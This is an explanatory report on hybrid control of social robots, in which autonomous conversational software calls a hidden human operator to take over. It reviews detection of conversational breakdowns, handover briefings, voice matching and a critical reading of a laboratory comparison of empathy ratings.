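# Hybrid control of social robots: autonomy with a human operator who takes over

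## What hybrid control is and why public robots use it

In hybrid control, a social robot talks and acts by itself while a human operator, usually out of sight, monitors it and can take over. Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues (2011), in *Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station*, illustrate this with an exchange between a visitor and their guide robot, a wheeled humanoid 120 cm tall. Floor sensors detect the visitor, and the robot rolls up, says hello and offers directions. When the speech recogniser picks up no answer, the robot repeats its offer while the software calls the operator, whose screen turns red. The visitor mentions wanting the bus stop. The operator hears this through the robot's microphone and picks the bus-stop directions from a menu. The robot then points to the exit and speaks the directions in its usual synthetic voice. After the visitor leaves, the robot goes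 back to operating by itself.

A takeover happens when the operator takes control from the software, and a handback happens when control returns to the software. Many studies call this arrangement "semi-autonomous". In this report, a social robot is a physical robot that deals with people through speech, gesture and other social behaviour. This excludes on-screen characters, although some experiments on hybrid control used one in place of a robot.

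### Between teleoperation and autonomy

A robot's autonomy usually means how far it can run without outside control. It ranges from teleoperation, where a person controls the robot from a distance with little or no help from software, to running with no operator at all. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* notes that a fully teleoperated robot needs a person's attention for the entire task, while a more autonomous one needs it only at intervals.

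Hybrid control covers a wide range between full teleoperation and full autonomy. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* defines semi-autonomy as intermittent control, in which the operator steps in where required and can also give high-level instructions that the robot carries out by itself. For example, an operator who understands what a visitor needs can pick "bus stop" from a menu, and the software works out where to point and what to say. Talking to the visitor through the robot's loudspeaker is also a takeover, but the operator does far more of the work.

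*Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey, treats hybrid control as a supervised form of teleoperation. Its example is a group of shopping mall robots that planned their own speech, gestures and movements while one person supervised them. In rare cases an operator had to take direct control to answer an unexpected question or steer around an obstacle that the software had no model of. The survey also describes the reverse, in which a human drives and software overrides the commands when it detects a hazard.

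Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) object to measuring autonomy on a single scale. For *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, they reviewed 500 research papers that mention autonomy. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label and 235 stated or implied a definition. In 178 of those 235, autonomy meant the degree to which the robot runs without a human operator. They argue that such a scale assumes more human involvement always means less robot involvement. A teleoperated robot and a swarm of drones both need a lot of human attention, but the teleoperated robot would sit idle without it, while the drones do much for themselves. Kim and colleagues also cite one study in which more autonomy raised people's trust in a robot and another in which it lowered it. They attribute the difference to how autonomy was understood, as less human intervention in one study and as cleverer behaviour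 in the other.

Hybrid control poses a further difficulty because the robot's place on the scale keeps changing. An operator who takes over for fifteen seconds of every minute produces the same hourly average as one who takes over for fifteen minutes straight, but the people talking to the two robots would have very different experiences.

### The difference from a Wizard of Oz study

To a visitor, hybrid control can look exactly like a Wizard of Oz study, an experiment in which a hidden human does what the machine cannot do. John Kelley named the method around 1980 at Johns Hopkins University, after the man behind the curtain in L. Frank Baum's novel. Kelley was developing a calendar program that took typed instructions in ordinary language. In the early sessions he did the program's work by hand, then gradually replaced his interventions with code until he no longer had to intervene.

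In a Wizard of Oz study, a human operator stands in for technology that does not exist yet so that researchers can see how people respond to it. The operator is needed only until the study ends. Under hybrid control, the operator is part of the service itself, for example by helping the robot direct a visitor to the bus stop. Shiomi and colleagues also describe a difference in design. Earlier Wizard of Oz robots had little autonomy, whereas their own system automated as much as possible apart from language and had to detect when it needed help.

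In practice, hybrid control and Wizard of Oz set-ups overlap. In *Semi-autonomous avatar enabling unconstrained parallel conversations*, Kawahara, Muramatsu and colleagues (2021) call their system a hybrid of a Wizard of Oz set-up and an autonomous one. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of 86 studies of robots that use large language models, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found semi-autonomous robots that received human help through a Wizard of Oz set-up. The name researchers give their method is therefore a poor guide. It is more useful to ask whether the robot could have kept going without the human, and whether anyone plans to keep the human after the research ends.

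### What goes wrong in public places

Speech recognition is the most obvious problem. A recogniser that had got over 90% of words right in laboratory tests with similar background noise correctly recognised only about one in five utterances at the station. Some people spoke too quietly, children shouted, and others used words or phrasings that the software did not cover.

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but a robot that recognizes every word still has to handle requests its designers didn't expect. *What should we know to develop an information robot?* reports that people ask for many things besides the places that designers of guide robots tend to assume they will name, and that an earlier robot in a shopping mall left such exceptions to a human operator. At the station, visitors asked the way to vending machines they could see a few metres away, mostly to find out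 what the robot could do. Several groups used the robot at once, although the designers had expected families to wait for one another. Many children just looked at it without speaking for ten seconds or more.

A robot's mistakes are hardest to detect when people don't complain, and most people who got a wrong answer from the robot just left. Shiomi and colleagues had programmed the software to listen for phrases such as "That isn't what I asked", but this doesn't catch people who walk off without saying one. A human who is watching can at least see them leave.

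*Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a three-day trial of a robot head with a projected face in a large British church that is also a visitor attraction. The robot conducted an exit survey and answered questions about the building's history in six languages. Some visitors walked up, stared while it tried to start a conversation, and wandered off. Others filmed it, and their phones hid their faces from its camera. People mistook the microphone for a button and tapped it or picked it up, which spoiled the sound. Adults as well as children touched the robot's face. Crowds formed around the robot, although the system had been set up to talk with one person. One member of a group called the robot "a whore" when it ended an off-topic conversation, which it was designed to do.

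These are one researcher's field notes, without video, so they show that such things happen but not how often. Blair and colleagues say that speech recognition and language models have made robots much more reliable than they were five years earlier, but that public places remain difficult.

An operator could solve only some of these problems. Someone listening in could deal with an odd question or a crowd, but could do little about visitors who never noticed the robot. Nor could they do much about the visitor who was happy to talk to ChatGPT on a phone but did not want to be seen using AI in public. Several other problems have cheaper remedies. Blair and colleagues suggest gluing the microphone down, labelling it, and adding a tablet that displays what the robot has heard. The case for an operator is strongest when a person is already talking to the robot and the conversation starts to go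 wrong.

### Two reasons to take over

A conversation can go wrong because the robot cannot do what the person wants, either because it did not catch the question or because its designers did not prepare it for that question. Telephone call centres have long passed callers to a human for this reason.

Kawahara and colleagues point out that a conversation can also go wrong when the robot makes no mistakes, because a user may get bored even if every reply is correct. This matters most in attentive listening, where the user does most of the talking and the robot encourages and responds. Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, designed their system around this problem, with an animated character on a screen as the listener. The operator has to find something to say that makes the person want to go on, such as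 a new topic or a better question about the old one.

The software can have trouble telling a speech recognition error from a visitor's lack of interest. The station robot called for help when it had twice detected no answer to its offer of directions. According to Shiomi and colleagues, the speech recogniser could have missed the answer, or the visitor might not have wanted directions. An operator who assumes the answer was missed and offers directions again will annoy a visitor who didn't want them.

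When an operator steps in to fix failed requests, the benefit is large and easy to count, because a visitor either gets correct directions or does not. Operators' attempts to revive a person's interest improve some questionnaire measures but not others.

### How researchers measure empathy and engagement

Perceived empathy is how far users say the robot understood and cared about what they told it, and researchers nearly always measure it with a questionnaire. Kawai and colleagues had users rate 19 statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement), then grouped the statements into broader measures with a statistical clustering method. The empathy measure is the average rating of five statements, which cover whether the agent showed the user empathy, whether it took the talk seriously, how intently and actively it listened, and how accommodating it was.

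Only one of the five items mentions empathy, and a user could agree with the other four about any attentive listener. *An Analysis of User Behaviors for Objectively Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2024) used a similar list with 69 students, who held eight-minute conversations about their difficulties during the COVID-19 pandemic. It averaged 18 items into one score per conversation, so "The robot showed empathy towards me" had the same weight as an item on whether the robot's words were natural. A high score may show little more than that the student liked the conversation. The station questionnaire had no question about empathy. The closest one was about how well the robot had understood the visitor.

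These ratings don't show that the robot or its operator felt empathy. The statements are about what the agent displayed, and a display of empathy is easy to produce. The listening system that Kawahara and colleagues describe runs a sentiment analysis on what the user has said and produces a matching remark, such as "That's great!", but they say themselves that it "does not show true empathy". The ratings also can't show whether an operator is moved by a visitor's story or is just good at the job. They measure the user's impression, which is worth measuring because it may well affect whether the user keeps talking.

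Engagement is a person's attention to an interaction and willingness to continue it, though some definitions emphasize attention and others willingness. To measure it, researchers ask users whether they would talk to the robot again, time the conversation or count its turns, and look at behaviour such as silences, gaze and the length of replies. Sometimes they have outside observers judge how engaged a person seems. Kawai and colleagues note that such observers still agree only inconsistently.

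Conversation length is easy to misread, though it is the most tempting of these measures because it needs no questionnaire. Wang and colleagues report that adding a language model cut interaction time by up to half in certain tasks, and they count this as a gain in efficiency. In attentive listening, a conversation half as long would look like a failure. At the station, people kept talking to a robot that did not react to anything they said, apparently out of fascination. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) found that the amount of interaction was not a measure of its quality, based on an experiment with 32 volunteers doing an unfamiliar task. The experiment compared a robot that continuously sought to engage people with one that took account of their attention and the task.

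### The cost of having someone there

An operator may improve the conversation, but someone has to be paid to be available even when the robot doesn't need help. A service has to account for this cost, whereas a Wizard of Oz study can ignore it because the study ends after a few days or weeks. Researchers often report the operator load, which is the share of time the operator spends in control, but the figure means little unless readers know whether the total time includes hours when nobody was talking to the robot.

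Shiomi and colleagues say that more operator time means more visitors correctly guided, but they chose to keep operator time low and accepted some failures. The other way to reduce staffing is to share one operator among several robots. Kawahara and colleagues calculate that if software handles 80% of a conversation, one operator can serve five people at once, in what they call an extremely simple scenario. Five people who each need the operator for a fifth of the time take up all of the operator's time, so the calculation holds only if no two of them ever need help at the same moment. Shiomi and colleagues hoped a few operators could look after hundreds of robots. With a hundred robots per operator, each robot could have at most 36 seconds of help an hour.

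## How control passes from robot to operator and back

One operator can look after several robots only if the calls for help come at the right moments. After a call, the robot has to keep the user talking while the operator finds out what the conversation is about. The operator speaks through the robot until the problem is resolved, then hands control back to the software.

Kawahara and colleagues built a prototype that runs through this cycle with three users at once. Each user talks to attentive-listening software on a laptop, which shows a still image in place of a robot. Once a minute, the software decides whether any of the three should talk to the operator. The operator sees running transcripts of all three conversations. The transcript of the user who has the operator is on a blue background, and the other two are on white. Ten seconds before a switch, the screen shows a notice with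 the reason for it. The operator then talks to that user directly until a later decision returns the user to the software.

Kawahara and colleagues tried the prototype on 18 students, half of whom talked to the software with no operator. The students who had an operator gave higher ratings for understanding, smoothness and satisfaction. The researchers don't report the size of these differences, and with nine students in each group, the ratings could easily have come out differently. The pilot does show that one person can follow three listening conversations and step into them.

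### Detecting trouble

The software makes three checks in a fixed order. It checks for silence first, because a user who has stopped talking may have run out of things to say and need help at once. Ten seconds without speech triggers a switch. This check is simple and reliable, but the software decides whether to switch only once a minute, so a user who falls silent just after a decision may wait most of a minute for the next.

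If the user is still talking, a language model labels each of the software's replies as appropriate or inappropriate. The software calls the operator if more than half of the replies in the past minute were labelled inappropriate. Kawahara and colleagues trained the model on replies that people had labelled, and its accuracy was 68.4%.

The last check, for boredom, uses a second model that classifies each minute of conversation as engaged or not, with 70.0% accuracy. It counts names and other content words in the user's speech, as well as the software's generic replies, such as "I see", which the researchers assumed were less likely to hold a user's interest. It does not use laughter, nodding or gaze, though the researchers were thinking of adding them.

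The 68.4% is for single replies and the 70.0% is for whole minutes, so they are not directly comparable. Taking a majority over several replies should cancel some of the errors, unless the model keeps misjudging the same kind of reply. Neither figure separates missed breakdowns from false alarms.

The way users speak could also help the software decide when to switch control between robot and operator. *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (Elmers, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) compares how people talk to ERICA, a humanlike android, when it runs by itself and when a hidden operator speaks through it. All the users thought it was running by itself. The researchers split recordings of 209 attentive-listening sessions and 73 practice job interviews into segments wherever the user paused for at least 200 milliseconds.

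In attentive listening, users spoke faster to the operator-controlled robot than to the autonomous one (6.56 Japanese characters per second against 6.04) and laughed in more segments (4.0% against 2.4%). In job interviews, laughter rose from 0.5% to 2.5% of segments with an operator, and short listening sounds such as "mm-hm" rose from 9.5% to 17.1%. Other behaviors changed in opposite directions in the two settings. With an operator, fillers such as "um" rose from 26.9% to 30.0% of segments in attentive listening but fell from 46.1% to 30.1% in interviews. Segments also got longer in attentive listening and shorter in interviews. A detector tuned to one kind of conversation may therefore fail in another.

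Elmers and colleagues also trained models to tell from a single segment whether the user was talking to an operator. In attentive listening, the best model was right 71% of the time, while always guessing "operator" would have been right 64% of the time. In the interviews, the best model reached 69%, compared with 51% for always giving the same answer. Loudness and pitch were among the most useful clues in both settings. Laughter hardly helped, presumably because it is so rare.

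I would be cautious about using such a model to call an operator. The operators' own voices came out of the robot's speaker, so users may have been responding to a human voice as much as to better conversation. The model also doesn't measure how well a conversation is going, only whether it seems operated or autonomous. Someone would still have to show that users who sound as though they are talking to a machine need an operator.

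### Why most calls may be needless

A detector with 70% accuracy can produce many false calls to the operator. Suppose that 10% of the minutes in a conversation contain a breakdown, and that the detector is right 70% of the time, both when there is a breakdown and when there isn't. In 100 minutes, it catches 7 of the 10 minutes with a breakdown, but it also raises the alarm in 27 of the 90 without one. The operator gets 34 calls, of which only 7, or about 21%, are needed.

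Software that never called the operator would be right in 90 of those 100 minutes, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here. For half of the calls to be needed, the detector would have to be right 90% of the time. If three users shared an operator, the same detector would produce about one call a minute. If each call took up a minute of the operator's time, as in the Kyoto prototype, false alarms alone would fill about four-fifths of that time.

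Whether that is acceptable depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the conversation is in trouble, *c* the cost of a needless call and *m* the cost of a missed breakdown. Calling the operator wastes *c* if nothing is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Not calling has an expected cost of *pm*. The software should call when *pm* is larger than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as:

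*p* > *c*/(*c* + *m*)

If a missed breakdown is four times as bad as a needless call, the threshold is 20%. The share of real breakdowns among the detector's calls in the illustration is just above that, so the operator should answer them even though nearly four in five are needless. If a missed breakdown is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 33% and the same calls aren't worth answering.

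The 20% threshold is right only if the operator always repairs the conversation. If takeovers work only half the time, *m* is halved and the threshold rises to 33%. The harm done by a needless call also depends on what the operator is doing. Kawahara and colleagues describe an operator who is helping a user who had fallen silent when the software moves the operator to another user, who has been getting inappropriate replies. A needless call at that moment does much more harm than one to an idle operator, so a shared operator needs a threshold that rises when they are busy.

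### Who decides on the takeover

Operators may fail to take over when the decision is left to them. An operator can hear the user and has better judgement than a classifier, so Kawai and colleagues initially left this decision to the operator in their listening system. In pilot sessions, they told operators to step in whenever the user seemed bored or the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users rated the system no better than one with no operator. The researchers suggest that the operators were new to the job, felt it was rude to interrupt, or couldn't tell when they were needed.

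The researchers then added takeover prompts based on four simple conditions, such as a long silence, so that the operator could see exactly why each prompt appeared. In the main experiment, the operator could click the takeover button only after a prompt, so the software controlled when a takeover was possible.

Operators seem to need less prompting when they have their own questions to ask. In *Simultaneous Job Interview System Using Multiple Semi-autonomous Agents* (Kawai, Muraki and colleagues, 2022), one interviewer oversaw three practice interviews at once while animated characters asked the standard questions. The software scored each answer from 0 to 2 for appropriateness, concreteness and conciseness, and showed the interviewer the total and keywords from the answer. The interviewer chose whom to question further. A company might pick applicants with high scores, while a trainer might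 pick those with low ones.

Thirty students tried both this system and one with no interviewer. Their average agreement that the interviewer listened to them rose from 3.29 to 4.14 out of 5, and their agreement that the interviewer understood them rose from 3.11 to 3.64. Ratings for smoothness and naturalness hardly changed. Follow-up questions are a normal part of interviewing, so the interviewer had little reason to feel rude asking them.

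An operator who can choose whether to take over may be busy elsewhere, so Sakai, Kawata and colleagues (2024) set a time limit in *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations*. Their robots ask aquarium visitors about their preferences, and the operator can press a button to take over and recommend a souvenir. If nobody presses it in time, the robots make the recommendation themselves.

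Users can also decide when a human takes over. *Auto311* (2023) describes an automated telephone system for non-emergency calls to public services. The system passes a call to a human when the caller repeatedly asks for one, when the software is uncertain about the information, or when it detects possible urgency. A request is the best evidence that a user wants a human, but users have to know that one is available. Requests also can't be the only trigger in a public place, where many dissatisfied people leave without complaining.

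### Keeping the user talking

The user still expects an answer after the operator has been called. Kawahara and colleagues say that the software should keep chatting if the operator isn't free. The ten seconds' notice helps the operator prepare, but a user who may already have been silent for ten seconds has to wait ten more. In the experiment by Kawai and colleagues, even an operator who was ready sometimes had to wait for a suitable moment to break in.

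A robot can use filler to cover short waits. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) compares two kinds for animated characters in virtual reality. One is a loading icon with a sound, which shows that a machine is working. The other is a thinking gesture with a spoken line, and the software picks both at random from three gestures and six lines.

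Such pauses can affect whether people think a human or a computer is in control. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 people how they made this judgment about a character. Thirteen took an unexplained delay before an answer as a sign of computer processing. Nineteen took visible thinking, such as looking away or saying "umm", as a sign of a human. Three thought an immediate, fluent answer pointed to a computer. One remarked that people hesitate for varying lengths of time. A robot that plays the same "let me think" before every takeover could therefore reveal that the hesitation is automated.

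A thinking noise will cover two or three seconds while the robot waits for the operator, but not ten. For longer waits the robot has to say something of substance, but if it asks a question, the operator arrives to hear the answer to a question they didn't ask. Sakai and colleagues avoid this by having two robots talk to each other and sum up the conversation while the operator listens.

### What the operator needs to read

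An operator who joins late needs to catch up quickly, so the Kyoto prototype highlights the names of people and places in the transcript. But keywords can mislead an operator who can't tell what the user said about them.

Yamashita and Higashinaka (2022), in *Optimal Summaries for Enabling a Smooth Handover in Chat-Oriented Dialogue*, used 560 text chats to test ways of briefing an operator who takes over a conversation. New pairs of people continued existing chats between two strangers. One person in each pair read the whole existing chat. The other, who played the operator, got one of seven kinds of briefing, ranging from a list of keywords to the entire chat.

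Operators did best when they read the last five messages word for word. Their partners rated them 4.66 out of 5 for fitting the context, compared with 4.19 when they had read only a written summary of the whole chat. Operators who read the full history also scored 4.66, but they had more than twice as much to read and scored slightly lower on several other measures. A written summary worked much better with the last message added.

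Yamashita and Higashinaka then checked a sample of ten chats for each kind of briefing for errors. Five people labelled the errors, assigning 59 labels to the chats with only a written summary, 39 to those with keywords and the last message, and 9 to those with the last five messages. Operators who had only a summary often repeated what someone had already said. Those with keywords sometimes contradicted themselves, apparently because they had guessed wrongly what the keywords meant. The labels came from only 35 faulty messages, so the exact numbers are only a rough guide.

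The operators in this experiment had three minutes to read, and nobody was waiting for them. The last five messages averaged about 210 Japanese characters, which is probably too much for an operator with ten seconds' notice to read carefully. The operators in the experiment also had clean text, whereas an operator of a speaking robot usually gets a transcript with speech recognition errors.

The best format also depends on the job. Yamashita and Higashinaka (2022), in *Data Collection for Empirically Determining the Necessary Information for Smooth Handover*, collected 60 conversations in which two operators took turns. Pairs of remarks, such as a question and its answer, were useful for recording the history. For consultations and sales, a list of labelled facts also helped. At a station, such a list might contain "destination: bus stop" and "has heavy luggage: yes".

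Commercial chatbots already pass context to human staff. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) lists products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that hand over the conversation history or an AI-written summary, but points out that this doesn't show whether the employee has understood the context. A robot's operator has even less opportunity to ask the user questions, because the robot has to speak them.

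### Speaking through the robot

Operators can speak for the robot by choosing from prepared lines or by talking into a microphone. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026) compared three interfaces for doing this. Each of five operators talked with each of five users through a robot head, once per interface, for a total of 75 five-minute conversations about ethical dilemmas. The operators controlled the robot throughout, so no takeover affected the comparison.

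With the most basic interface, operators saw the user on video, read a transcript of the user's speech and pressed buttons for scripted lines. A second interface added live sound from the user's microphone. With the third interface, operators wore a virtual reality headset and spoke freely in their own voices, while the robot copied their facial expressions and head movements.

| | Transcript and buttons | Live sound and buttons | Virtual reality |
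|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap before the robot answered | 6.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Changes of speaker in which the robot interrupted the user | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| User's speaking time | 93 s | 106 s | 123 s |
| Robot's speaking time | 87 s | 111 s | 78 s |
| How much users liked the robot (out of 5) | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Operators' workload (higher is harder) | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Ease of use for operators (out of 100) | 38 | 62 | 43 |

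Live sound was the only difference between the first two interfaces, and it shortened the gap between speaking turns by four seconds. Operators therefore respond much more slowly in any system that makes them rely on transcripts. Even the shortest gap was about ten times the usual 200 milliseconds between people.

Virtual reality had little further effect on the gap, but with it the robot interrupted much less and users talked more. It isn't clear how much of this came from the headset and how much from free speech, a human voice or a livelier face. The operators found virtual reality the most demanding. One felt overwhelmed because "I really tried to perform", and another felt more responsible for the user. The workload figures are only a rough indication, because there were just five operators, all with performing experience and an hour's practice.

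The human voice also made some users suspect that there was an operator. When asked afterwards, 42% of users suggested that a human might have been controlling the robot in the virtual reality condition, and about half of these mentioned the voice. The problem is worse under hybrid control, because the user hears the robot's usual voice change in the middle of a conversation.

The simplest way to keep the robot's voice the same during a takeover is to let the operator choose or type words for the robot to say in its usual synthetic voice, but this is slower and less flexible than talking. Kawai and colleagues instead let the operator talk and used software to make the operator's voice sound more like the synthetic one. The match was poor, so the change was obvious to users, and the researchers think it may have made takeovers jarring.

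Sakai and colleagues made the robot's voice more like the operator's. Members of their laboratory recorded every line in the robot's script through a voice changer, and the operator later spoke through a changer with the same settings. This gives the robot and the operator the same kind of voice without speech synthesis, but it only works if the designers know in advance everything the robot will say by itself. A robot that generates its replies with a language model would need a synthetic voice. Kawahara and colleagues suggest building a synthetic voice for each operator, or combining synthesis with voice conversion.

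A voice also has to suit the robot's appearance. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) describes an android whose software slightly raises the pitch of the operator's voice while keeping some of its character.

If the robot has a mouth, its movements have to match the operator's words. The android-like robot in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) moves its mouth in real time as the operator talks. Sakai and colleagues estimate the mouth shapes from the operator's original voice, before the voice changer alters it. The altered sound and the movement then have to reach the user together. People notice lip-sync faults most when they are looking for them, as a participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues was after hearing that a computer controlled the character.

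*Research and development on unconstrained spoken dialogue* (2023) calls for robots that move smoothly between remote and autonomous conversation. It is a progress report from JST, the Japanese science agency that funded the Kyoto prototype. Smooth switching doesn't require hiding the operator. In the Kyoto pilot, the image on the user's screen showed whether the user was talking to the operator or the software.

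### Handing back

The mechanism for ending a takeover is simple. In the listening system of Kawai and colleagues, the operator clicks the microphone button again. The operator of the aquarium robots presses a stop button after making the recommendation. In the Kyoto prototype, the once-a-minute decision also determines whether control returns to the software. In *Auto311*, control never returns to the software, because the automated part of the call ends once a human takes it.

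Making the conversation continue sensibly is harder. In the design by Kawahara and colleagues, the user's speech goes straight to the operator during a takeover instead of through the speech recogniser. Unless something else records that speech, the software resumes without it and may ask about a topic the operator has just covered. This matters little for a robot that acts as an attentive listener, since most of its replies depend only on the user's latest remark, but a guide robot will look broken if it offers directions the operator has already given.

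Users may also notice that the robot has become less capable. Zhang and colleagues tested changes of control using virtual characters. Each of the 24 participants interviewed four characters, asking the same five questions. A computer controlled one character throughout, and a human controlled another throughout. Control of the other two changed after the second answer, from computer to human for one and from human to computer for the other. The experimenters truthfully told participants who was in control at the start but didn't mention that this could change.

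Afterwards, participants rated how human-controlled each character had seemed. Both characters that began under human control scored significantly higher than both that began under computer control, and the researchers found no evidence that a switch changed participants' minds. The pattern was the same when participants watched recordings of the interviews and moved a slider to show who they thought was in control, even though they now knew that control might have changed.

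How much participants liked the characters did depend on whether a human or the computer controlled them later in the interview. They liked a character more when a human took over from the computer than when the computer stayed in control, and less when the computer took over from a human than when the human stayed in control. So a takeover can improve the conversation, and a handback can make it worse, without the user noticing the change.

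Handovers will be harder to hide on real robots. The "computer" in this experiment played recordings of the same experimenter who controlled the characters live, following the same script, so the voice never changed and the answers were equally good. Participants also based their first impression on both what the experimenters told them and how the character behaved, and the experiment can't separate the two. The human answered three of the five questions when taking over from the computer, but only two when handing over to it, so the experiment can't show whether people liked the later human control because it lasted longer or because it was fresher in their minds when they filled in the questionnaire.

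## Laboratory comparisons: empathy and engagement with and without an operator

The computer in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues followed a script. Software that has to make up its own replies usually does worse than a person, and under hybrid control the operator speaks for only a small part of the conversation. To find out how much such an operator adds, Kawai and colleagues compared three versions of their attentive-listening system: the software alone, an operator who did all the talking, and a hybrid in which an operator stepped in when the software prompted them to.

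The software relies on keywords and set phrases. If the user's words express a feeling, it makes a matching remark, such as "That's a shame". Otherwise it tries to build a question around a keyword ("What type of ramen did you eat?") or repeats the keyword. When the speech recogniser's confidence in a keyword is low, the software says "I see" or "OK". If the user says nothing for more than five seconds, it asks a question to get them talking again.

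### When the software prompts the operator

The pilot, in which nearly half of the operators never stepped in, had no prompts. For the main experiment, the researchers added a prompt that appears under any of four conditions:

- The user has been silent for more than four seconds.
- The user's last two turns were each less than 20 speech sounds long.
- The software's last three replies were all stock phrases such as "I see".
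- None of the software's last four replies contained an emotional remark or a follow-up question.

Silence and stock phrases are also among the warning signs in the Kyoto prototype. The conditions based on the software's replies also detect some speech recognition problems, because the software uses stock phrases when it can't find a keyword with high enough confidence. In one of the paper's examples, a user talks about an evening of window shopping, leaving at closing time, and the cold. The software answers "OK", "I see" and "Yes" in turn, and the third reply triggers a prompt.

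Kawai and colleagues set the thresholds by applying them to recordings of earlier sessions with the autonomous system. They wanted prompts to occur in most sessions while the software still did most of the talking. They needed an experiment because recordings can't show whether a takeover at those points would have helped. The silence threshold gives the operator little time to act, because the prompt comes after four seconds of silence and the software asks a question of its own about one second later.

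### Eight minutes with each system

Sixty university students took part, 20 for each version. After some time to think, each student talked for eight minutes to an animated character on a screen about a subject of their choice, such as a recent holiday. The researchers published the paper in February 2024 but don't say when they ran the sessions. The software had no large language model, and they mention adding one only as a possible improvement.

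In the hybrid version, the operator could watch and hear the student and read a transcript, but could take over only after a prompt. The researchers told the operator to say something short that would keep the conversation on track, and not to chat over several turns. The operator could also make the character look happy, sad, angry or surprised, or make it laugh.

The fully operated version scored highest on all five questionnaire measures. The hybrid version had a higher average than the autonomous one on all five, but the difference was statistically significant only for empathy and interest, not for naturalness, satisfaction or timing. Differences as large as those for empathy and interest would occur less than one time in 20 if the two versions were equally good. The interest measure averages two statements, that the agent showed interest in the conversation and that it responded with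 special care.

The operator spoke very little, for an average of 18.5 seconds per session and about three seconds at a time. The median number of takeovers was 4.5 per session, with a range from 0 to 14, and four of the 20 students had none. The operator's speech took up about 4% of the conversation time, which excludes idle time between users. This figure greatly understates the labour, because it leaves out the pauses before and after each takeover and the time the operator spent listening to the rest of the eight-minute conversation.

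Of the 16 students who experienced a takeover, 12 agreed that the takeovers had improved the conversation and three disagreed. Ten agreed that the timing was appropriate and four disagreed. Eleven thought the number of takeovers was about right, three thought there were too many, and two wanted more.

All five ratings tended to be slightly lower when there were more takeovers, with correlations ranging from −0.08 for naturalness to −0.32 for satisfaction (−1 is a perfect negative relationship and 0 is none). Kawai and colleagues conclude that the number of takeovers has little influence on how users see the agent.

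The correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion. With only 20 sessions, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed. Prompts also appear when a conversation is going badly, so the sessions with the most takeovers were probably the most difficult to begin with. Takeovers could have improved those sessions a great deal and still left them no better than the easy ones.

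When Kawai and colleagues plotted the individual ratings, the hybrid and autonomous versions looked much the same at the top of the range, but the autonomous version had more low ratings, particularly for empathy. They suggest that an operator mainly helps people who find it hard to talk to a listening machine, and that people who find it easy don't need one. The prompts fit this explanation, because a student who talks at length will never trigger the ones for silence and short turns.

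This is only a suggestion, however, because each student tried just one version, so the experiment cannot show that someone who disliked the autonomous version would have liked the hybrid one. In a group of 20, three or four unusually harsh raters would be enough to produce the same result.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Kawai and colleagues ran the three versions as separate experiments and don't report assigning students to them at random. A significance test accounts for chance differences between groups, but not for systematic ones, which could arise if, for example, the researchers recruited one group at a different time or in a different way.

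They also tested five measures and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. If the two versions were equal and the five measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be about 23%, and the chance of two or more would be about 2%. But the measures are not independent, since a student who likes the agent will tend to rate everything about it more highly. Two significant results together are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the measures were independent.

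The lack of a significant difference on the other three measures is also weak evidence that no difference exists. With 20 students in each group, an experiment has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is usually considered medium-sized. The hybrid version may well have been more satisfying than the autonomous one, so the results don't show that operators improve empathy but not satisfaction.

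Another problem is that one person operated every hybrid session and knew the aim of the experiment. Kawai and colleagues point out that this person could step in only after a prompt, which limited the possible bias. But the prompts controlled only when the operator spoke, and a good listener who knows the aim can choose better words. A different person operated the fully operated version, so part of the difference between the two versions may be due to the operators.

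It isn't clear how much the prompts contributed, because the operators changed too. The pilot had several operators who were new to the job and received no prompts, while the main experiment had one well-informed operator who did. The hybrid system beat the autonomous one only in the main experiment. A fairer test would have the same person operate the system with and without prompts.

The students in the hybrid group also knew that an operator was listening and could take over. That knowledge alone could lead them to agree that the agent "was listening intently", even if the operator never spoke. Four students had no takeovers, so they talked only to the software while knowing that someone was there. They come closest to a test of this effect, but they are too few to show anything. In a proper test, researchers would tell every participant about an operator but let the operator speak to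 only half of them. Users in the pilot rated the system no better than the autonomous one. If they also knew about the operator, this suggests that knowing had little effect by itself, but Kawai and colleagues don't say whether they knew.

The voice changed each time the operator took over, which may have lowered the hybrid version's ratings for naturalness and timing. With better-matched voices, the improvement on those measures might have been larger. But participants may also have given the operator credit for remarks that would have seemed routine in the synthetic voice, because they could hear that a human was speaking.

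Finally, the experiment used an on-screen character instead of a robot, and a physical body can affect empathy ratings on its own. *ERICA* (2021) describes a comparison between the android of that name, which people talked to over a video call, and an on-screen character called Nora. Participants rated the android as significantly more empathetic and attentive, and some said its gestures reflected their emotions, although the two were unrelated. Even so, only 52.6% preferred the android overall, mainly because it was slow to answer. If a robot's body already makes it seem empathetic, an operator may have less to add, but a body may also give the operator more ways to show empathy. An experiment without a robot can't distinguish between these possibilities.

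### Which listening skills an operator improves

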